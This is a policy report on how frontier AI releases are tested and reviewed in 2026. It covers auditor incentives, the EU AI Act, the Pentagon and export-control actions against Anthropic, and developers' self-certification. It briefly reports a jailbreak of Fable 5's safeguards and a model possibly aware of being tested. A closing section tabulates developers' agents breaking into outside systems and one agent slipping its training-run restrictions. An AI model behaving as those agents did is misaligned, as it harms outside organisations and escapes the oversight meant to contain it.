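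The bill gives the power to stop a release to the Secretary of Commerce, not the verifiers. The Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because that condition would be written into law, a court could check whether an order met it, but this helps developers little if officials can still use export controls instead.

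Neither bill had passed by late November. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when any unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again. The version described in the article would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

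Trahan has already moved towards what a Democratic majority might want. The FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published a summary of a new version, which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. This change makes the bill more attractive to safety groups and less attractive to companies that wanted a single national rule.

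### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period, rather than receiving a finished model for a few weeks. They can watch how staff use an unreleased model and raise concerns before the company sets a launch date. This would help with incidents like the Gemini break-ins.

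American bank supervisors have long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks. These examiners learn things they would not find in written reports, but they also come to value the good opinion of the people they work among. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision before the financial crisis, and he found its staff too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between AI companies and letting them report directly to someone outside would each reduce the risk of such deference.

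AI evaluators also lack the legal authority that bank examiners have. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that outside testers now get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. They want developers to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The September pledges improve on release-by-release access, but a company could still end the arrangement if an evaluator became inconvenient.

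### The European Union's check after release

The EU's AI Act leaves the first judgment to the developer. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers also bring in independent evaluators in many cases.

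The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

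This arrangement gives developers the published rules, defined authority and court they lacked in June. It also avoids a queue before launch. But it does little about published weights, because a recall can only stop a company from selling access in Europe.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who chooses and pays the tester | Who can block a release | Default rule | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
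| Hassabis's standards body | The body tests, mostly with industry money | Nobody at first; later the body, by refusing a pass | The release proceeds while review is voluntary; undecided after that | Undecided; in FINRA's case the SEC, then a court |
| OpenAI's June framework | CAISI tests; developers hire separate annual auditors | Nobody | The developer may release once the deadline passes | Nobody, since CAISI only recommends |
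| Regulatory markets | The developer chooses and pays a licensed private regulator | The private regulator, if its rules allow | Each regulator's rules decide | Undecided |
| Embedded evaluators | The company agrees to admit them | Nobody outside the company | The release proceeds | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers use licensed verifiers in a competitive market | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The release proceeds unless the Secretary intervenes | Presumably the federal courts |
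| EU AI Act | The provider tests; the Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission, usually after release | The release proceeds | The EU's courts |

The later stage of Hassabis's proposal comes closest to requiring every frontier model to pass testing before release. The other designs mostly let developers release a model before testing is finished. That will reassure developers, but it offers much less to security officials who worry about published weights.

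### Shopping for a lenient auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. The problem could be worse in AI because an auditor would have perhaps half a dozen possible clients, and losing one could put it out of business.

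There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit regardless of the real figure. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

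The first two changes would transfer easily to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Repeating measurements would be harder, because two competent, honest teams may get different results from the same model. An honest auditor could also apply a weak standard. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the work of defining "safe" and "tested" to be funded only from outside the AI industry, while the companies pay for shared testing tools. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups make a similar request, in which the government would set binding standards and independent auditors would check compliance.

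Defenders of the accord can answer that a company choosing its own auditor can at least choose a good one quickly, and that missing obvious problems hurts an auditor's reputation. This answer would be more convincing if outsiders could read the audit reports, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

### Too few people who can do the work

The Institute for Security and Technology finds that there is not yet a meaningful pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI. The accord's signatories have nonetheless agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, CNA reports, so some of those auditors will presumably be doing this work for the first time.

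The Institute suggests letting the government do the testing. It points out that FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking cloud services, relies on accredited private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine themselves. That reason mostly does not apply to frontier AI, which has roughly five developers. Government testers could start sooner, would not need the companies' fees and could work close to secret intelligence. But government testing would lose much of the benefit of a third party, because a developer that fears officials would not be reassured by having them run the tests unless somebody independent could review what they did with the results.

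Nguyen and colleagues would instead enlarge the pool of evaluators, with scholarships in return for public service and staff on loan from the companies to build testing tools. They also propose conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a career of its own rather than a step towards a job at a developer. The Institute sees the same risk of conflicts of interest in CAISI's hiring, since nearly all the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. It proposes cooling-off periods and rules that keep evaluators away from their former employers' models. These restrictions would make evaluators more trustworthy but harder to find, and training new ones will take years.

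### Testers without access to secrets

A private tester may find that a model can break into an electricity network but not know whether a hostile state already has a tool that can do the same. Security officials can reasonably say that this makes the tester's judgment incomplete.

Despite this difficulty, the whole tester does not have to be a government agency. Private contractors run most of the US national laboratories and employ thousands of people with security clearances. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and his co-authors suggest a small group with clearances inside the intelligence community. The group would use secret knowledge of threats to help the testers improve their tests, but would not write the tests. The results would come at three levels: a public rating, a confidential report for the developer and a classified account of any dangerous capability. Nguyen and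 his co-authors want to set these levels before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

A body with early access to every leading model would still attract spies, just as a government review might. The government also decides who holds a clearance, so an agency that disliked a tester's conclusions could delay clearances for the tester's staff or withhold the intelligence they needed, and the developer might never learn why the review had stalled. A law could reduce that risk by giving the tester a right to the relevant intelligence and letting an independent official settle disputes over access.

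## Would the state use its power arbitrarily? The interventions of 2026

Developers who oppose a government veto over releases mostly expect officials to misuse it. In 2026 the US government took two actions against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so that expectation can now be compared with a short record. Government action can be arbitrary because officials have a bad reason, such as punishing a critic, or because they have a decent reason but follow no rules that anyone else can check. Evidence of missing rules is much easier to find than evidence of bad motives.

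### The quarrel over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

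In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote the surveillance laws.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would let the government shut it out of defence contracts. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, later pointed out that by making both threats Hegseth had treated Anthropic as a danger to national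 security and also as essential to it.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two procurement statutes. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, he wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Michael now sits on Clayton's task force.

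None of this kept a model from the public, and a government may choose its suppliers. But Hegseth's instruction went well beyond declining to buy, because Anthropic would have lost every customer that also worked for the military. The instruction came a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Developers could reasonably treat this as evidence of how officials might use a veto over releases.

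### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the August ruling, the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, and officials had not explained why such tests would miss a hidden fault.

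The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives officials had considered. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

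The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reached the opposite result on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

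The statute in that case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that a supplier could therefore be a risk without meaning any harm. It was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude might constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

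The two courts also disagree about motive. The appeals court found that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. It agreed that the department had skipped steps the statute requires before an exclusion, but called this a harmless error. That may be the most worrying part of the ruling for developers, because if courts excuse skipped steps whenever officials cite national security, the procedures in an approval law would protect companies less than its supporters expect.

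For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation and related actions by other agencies, but the second designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

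### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The second intervention did stop a release. In early June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public, a version of its strongest model with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

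At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but mentions no deadline. The company had no reliable way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

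Anthropic said the letter gave no specific account of the security concern and that officials described their evidence only orally. The company understood that the officials had learned of a jailbreak. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

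Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But according to O'Brien, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos cannot speak for the whole industry, and he may not have known everything officials knew. Without a written account from the government, outsiders could not tell whether officials had better evidence than the companies did.

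On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed, so the decision makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They had vetted the defenders and could not vet the public.

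Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and customers began to get the model back after 19, which explains why published counts differ. The return was not quite complete. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back gradually, and MLex reports that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations. The Cato Institute says Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that limit its abilities and hand requests to weaker models more often.

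Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the June order had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. Lutnick may have used "approve" loosely, but the word is fairly accurate, because Anthropic could not offer the model again until the government agreed.

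### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The third intervention involved no order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. O'Brien reports that officials had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that the release was also limited to the United States. According to AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), OpenAI said on 8 July that the public would get the model the next day, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

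OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also acknowledged that unforeseen dangers might appear when people combined the model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have shown some caution anyway, but it objected to a process in which the government chose the customers.

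OpenAI could legally have refused. But two weeks earlier the government had shown it could take a competitor's best model off the market in an evening, so the risk of refusing was clear even without a written threat. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

### What export law allows

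The Commerce Department's export powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Normally a company can look up its product on a published control list. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Mondaq notes that Nvidia received one about chip sales to China. The requirement can take effect at once, and an individual who wilfully breaks export law risks up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have been reluctant to test the directive by ignoring it.

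The law also applies inside the United States. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in an American office counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. This helps explain why the directive covered foreign staff in California as well as customers in Canada. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

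It is doubtful that the law applies to a model that people use over the internet. A customer sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. The bureau's earlier guidance on cloud computing generally did not treat running software on a provider's machines as an export of that software. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled items, chiefly rented AI chips, but the Senate did not pass it. Many legislators evidently thought the existing law had a gap.

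Officials could reply that the model's answers may contain controlled technology, because export rules have covered some tools for breaking into computers since 2022. That would be a good argument for restricting certain answers, but a weaker one for barring a Canadian from asking the model to draft a contract. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive after its Canadian teams lost access. The government may argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls.

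Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and it had good reason to under the export control statute. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that makes agencies consult before they write rules and lets courts strike down unreasonable decisions. Lin relied on that act when she called Hegseth's designation "arbitrary and capricious", but a company fighting an export control cannot use it in the same way. Such a company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, and the restriction normally stays in force during the review.

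In court, it can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. Lin rejected Anthropic's version of it, though she ruled for the company on almost everything else.

Constitutional claims are more promising, and there are two kinds. A company could argue, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, that officials used a lawful power to punish it for its opinions. The Cato Institute and other groups supported that argument in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). To win, a company would need evidence of the officials' motives, and none has emerged about the June directive.

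It could also argue that code and the text a model writes are speech, so a licence requirement is a restraint on publication. That argument had some success in disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. The government would answer that it was controlling what the model does, such as finding a way into a network, not what anybody says. That answer is fairly strong for hacking, but the directive also stopped foreign nationals from using Fable 5 for essays, translations and legal research. A court that took the speech claim seriously would probably ask why officials could not have restricted only the dangerous uses.

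### Five procedural standards

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. Writing in Tech Policy Press in August, she proposed judging any such process by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

- What brings a model under review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
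- Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy wants reviews to have a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named law, with written reasons. A different government authority would hear appeals. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

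Her questions translate into five standards that work for all three interventions, including the designation, which was not a release decision.

| Standard | Supply-chain designation | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | Partly met: both statutes define the risk, though one definition is very broad | Not met | Not met |
| Time limit | Not met: the exclusion is open-ended | Not met: no known end date; lifted after 18 days | Not met: no published end date; lasted 13 days |
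| Stated reasons | Partly met: a brief letter at first, with the full reasoning only after Anthropic sued | Not met: no specifics in the letter, and evidence given orally | Not met: only a general concern about cyber risk |
| Appeal | Met, but only afterwards: courts examined both designations | Barely met: Commerce can reconsider, and courts can do little | Not met: there was no formal decision to appeal |
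| Equal treatment | Disputed: the two courts disagree about whether officials punished criticism | Doubtful: Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could do the same work, and no order against that model is known | Partly met: both leading rivals faced limits in June, but on no published criteria for approving customers |

The designation does best in the table, although it is the only one of the three that a court has called retaliation. The statutes required the department to put its reasons in writing and defend them, even though they did not stop Hegseth from acting in haste. Lin could then compare the memo with what officials had said and done that week. If someone in the Commerce Department had wanted to retaliate against Anthropic in June, there would be much less written evidence of it. The lack of records also makes it hard for honest officials to prove that they acted for security reasons.

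### Licensing without known requirements

Dean Ball made a long case against the June interventions in *What Should Be Done*, an essay published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on 26 June. Ball contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan while working in the White House. He also has ties to OpenAI, whose model the government was restricting that day, and he opens the essay by saying that it does not give the company's view.

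Ball argues that the United States now has a licensing system in which nobody knows how to get a licence. Even the administration, in his view, did not know what a company would have to do before officials were comfortable with the public release of a model as capable as Mythos. He blames this partly on a lack of expertise. Senior officials had dismissed the new head of CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, within days of his hiring, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

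Ball argues that even a short delay is expensive for a developer, because a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and prices fall. A 19-day interruption uses up a noticeable part of that time. He also worries that restricting the strongest models to about a hundred companies and the government gives more power to organisations that already have plenty. And he thinks developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do while it is offline.

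Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Within two weeks they had allowed the public release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, although no standard had appeared. His main criticism still holds, and the approvals may even strengthen it. If officials change their minds without publishing a reason, the next developer cannot learn from the decision what it should do differently.

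The Cato Institute went further and called the informal arrangement worse than formal licensing, which it also opposes. A drug regulator must at least give reasons tied to specific risks, under a law that defines its powers. In this case, another private company raised the alarm, Anthropic privately negotiated its way back, and the public learned of it from the press. Ranking licensing above the informal arrangement is a notable concession from a libertarian organisation, though Cato had already taken Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case.

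Cato claims that companies will face retaliation if they do not submit to testing. This claim fits the facts less well, because Anthropic had taken part in testing and the government still acted against it.

### The government's defence

Officials had good grounds for worrying about these models. Anthropic had warned them about Mythos in April, and Fable 5 is essentially the same model with safeguards added. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills at once. An official who hears that researchers have bypassed the safeguards, and who cannot yet tell how much the method unlocks, has a reasonable case for acting first and investigating afterwards. A hosted model also suits a temporary stop, because the company can switch it back on. Ball, despite his criticism, calls the underlying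 security concerns serious and legitimate.

The government can also point out that both restrictions lasted less than the 30 days that the June order allows for a voluntary review. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Fortune that in two weeks the department had worked to keep America in the lead "while safeguarding our security". If officials had wanted to ruin Anthropic, they would hardly have let it return to the market within three weeks. They also asked its chief rival to accept limits, which counts against the idea that they were singling out a critic.

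How quickly the model returned doesn't show that the shutdown was necessary. If the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic says, customers needlessly lost the model for 19 days. If it was serious, the new guardrails may have fixed it, and the intervention did some good. The public evidence fits both accounts. A short emergency order, followed within a few days by written reasons to the company, would have given officials the same protection on the first night and left a record that somebody could check.

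In June, officials facing a sudden warning also had the excuse that they had no finished review process to follow, because the agencies had until August to write their procedures. They have a process now, but it is secret, so a developer still cannot look up the threshold, when the clock starts or the grounds for extending a review.

### What later releases would show

The release of a frontier model without visible trouble is little evidence of whether the government's practice has become regular. The government may have reviewed the model and found no problems, it may not have looked, or the developer may have accepted conditions that neither side announced. De Mooy's yearly figures would help distinguish these cases, even without company names.

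Comparing pairs of releases would be more informative. If two companies launch models with similar hacking skills a few weeks apart, officials should treat them alike or be able to point to a difference in the models or their safeguards. The comparison would be especially useful if one company was on good terms with the administration and the other had recently criticised it. The model that Anthropic delayed for six weeks at the end of November may be one half of such a pair, since the company is still fighting the Pentagon in court.

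If officials impose another restriction, it will be easier to judge than a quiet release. Officials who had settled into a regular practice would name the law they were using, give the developer written reasons, and set a date for the restriction to end unless renewed. They would also let the developer argue its case before someone who had not imposed the restriction.

No developer has yet tested whether the June order's review is voluntary. Anthropic showed the government its model before launch, and OpenAI agreed to the limits that officials requested. The test will be whether the Commerce Department sends a letter to a developer that declines the review and still releases a model above the NSA's threshold.

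## Can a developer's own certificate be believed?

A developer that declined the government's review would be asking officials to take its word that the model was safe. Security officials have reason to doubt it even if the developer is honest. A release can benefit the company but leave everyone else worse off, and the company may not know what its own model has done. Developers can answer that they held back several models in 2026 when no law required it.

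### A release that pays the developer and costs everyone else

An example with invented numbers shows the problem with the incentive. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend two more months on its safeguards. Releasing now carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $200 billion in damage, an expected harm of $2 billion, and the extra work would remove that chance. Early release is worth $1.5 billion to the public as a whole, including $500 million to the developer. The developer should wait, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit by $500 million.

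But if the developer would bear 5 per cent of the damage, and victims, insurers and taxpayers the rest, it weighs its own expected loss of $100 million against a gain of $500 million and releases the model.

Honest reporting does not solve this problem. With these numbers, the public should want to wait whenever the chance of the accident is above 0.75 per cent, but the developer would wait only if it were above 5 per cent. A developer that truthfully reported a 3 per cent chance would still prefer to release. The same conflict can arise with other numbers whenever the developer's share of the gain is larger than its share of the harm.

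The developer also makes its own estimate of the probability of an accident. If its staff put the chance at 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the expected harm falls to $1 billion, and early release appears to benefit everyone. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to say which figure is right, and people who have spent a year building a model may lean towards the lower one without meaning to deceive anyone.

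### How liability, reputation and a listing change the sum

In the example, the developer would wait if it expected to pay for more than a quarter of the damage. Liability law could in principle create that expectation, at least for the richest companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's pre-listing filing, reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November raised another $81 billion, according to WPXI. But the company has promised much of its money to suppliers, and victims would first have to show that it was at fault.

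In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however large the damage. He accepts that liability alone cannot ensure safety. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, goes further and argues that limited liability, which protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, makes sense only if someone can compensate the victims. It proposes that developers carry insurance and pay into compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. An insurer would have a reason to examine the model, although it would struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

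Reputation gives a developer another reason to wait, but part of the damage from an accident falls on its competitors. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because careful companies can be harmed by a careless one's accident, they have a commercial motive to ask for rules that bind the others.

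The 5 per cent share is misleading for the worst accidents, because the people who run the company could be among the victims. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Fear of that outcome should make a developer more careful, but it has less effect if the developer expects a competitor to build the same model a few months later.

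A stock market listing can make a developer's certificate either more or less believable. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while much of its computing cost is fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. Thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Common Dreams argues that such contracts, together with quarterly promises to shareholders, create a strong incentive not to pause, even if the company's own safety researchers recommend it. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic, in its draft filing, described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

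Anthropic's founders have some protection from this pressure. They jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't force them to release a model. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This lets the directors accept a costly delay but doesn't require them to.

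Selling shares also makes it riskier to lie, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. It also wrote that its ability to assess a model's safety is significantly limited because the model may be aware of being tested. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, so these warnings prove little about how dangerous the models are. But they do show that Anthropic will not give investors the assurance that the public would have to accept under self-certification.

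### What companies did with earlier promises

The most careful study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for the answers in material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

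OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 and Nvidia 50. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13. The average was just over half. These results cover five of the six companies that signed the September accord, because xAI was not part of the 2023 commitments.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the promise security officials probably care about most. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, and the lower figure fits the individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

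A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company did in private, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did. A company might also have good reason not to describe its security in detail. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that the companies ignored them. But a certificate is supposed to let other people rely on a claim, and after 17 months outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and require each company to publish what it has done.

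Anthropic's record shows that a developer can weaken even a precise promise. In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change openly and added new reports on risk, but the promise no longer applies in a close race, when pausing would most hurt its competitive position. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

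### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

Between July and September 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had accessed computer systems without permission. The list below draws mainly on KTVU. The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report, the month of Anthropic's first case from Anadolu Agency, and the date of OpenAI's September incident from Press Trust of India.

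| Developer | What happened | When | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test | May | 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic | Claude models got into three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 30 July, after a review of 141,000 past test runs |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | 11–13 July | 21 July, a day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents |
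| Meta | Muse got into another company's systems during a test by an outside firm | Date not public | 5 August |
| OpenAI | An agent in a training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

The delays vary widely. Google took at least 15 weeks to tell the public, and did so only after a journalist asked, though it may have warned the three companies privately before then. Anthropic's first case was at least three months old when the company announced it. OpenAI was much quicker in September, when it noticed the problem itself and stopped the affected run.

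The Hugging Face attack is more troubling for self-certification than these intervals suggest. Hugging Face detected the attack first and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover it. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, nine days after OpenAI's announcement had given every developer a reason to look. A legal duty to report within 15 days of discovery, such as California's, would not have helped in the meantime, because the 15 days don't start until the company discovers the incident.

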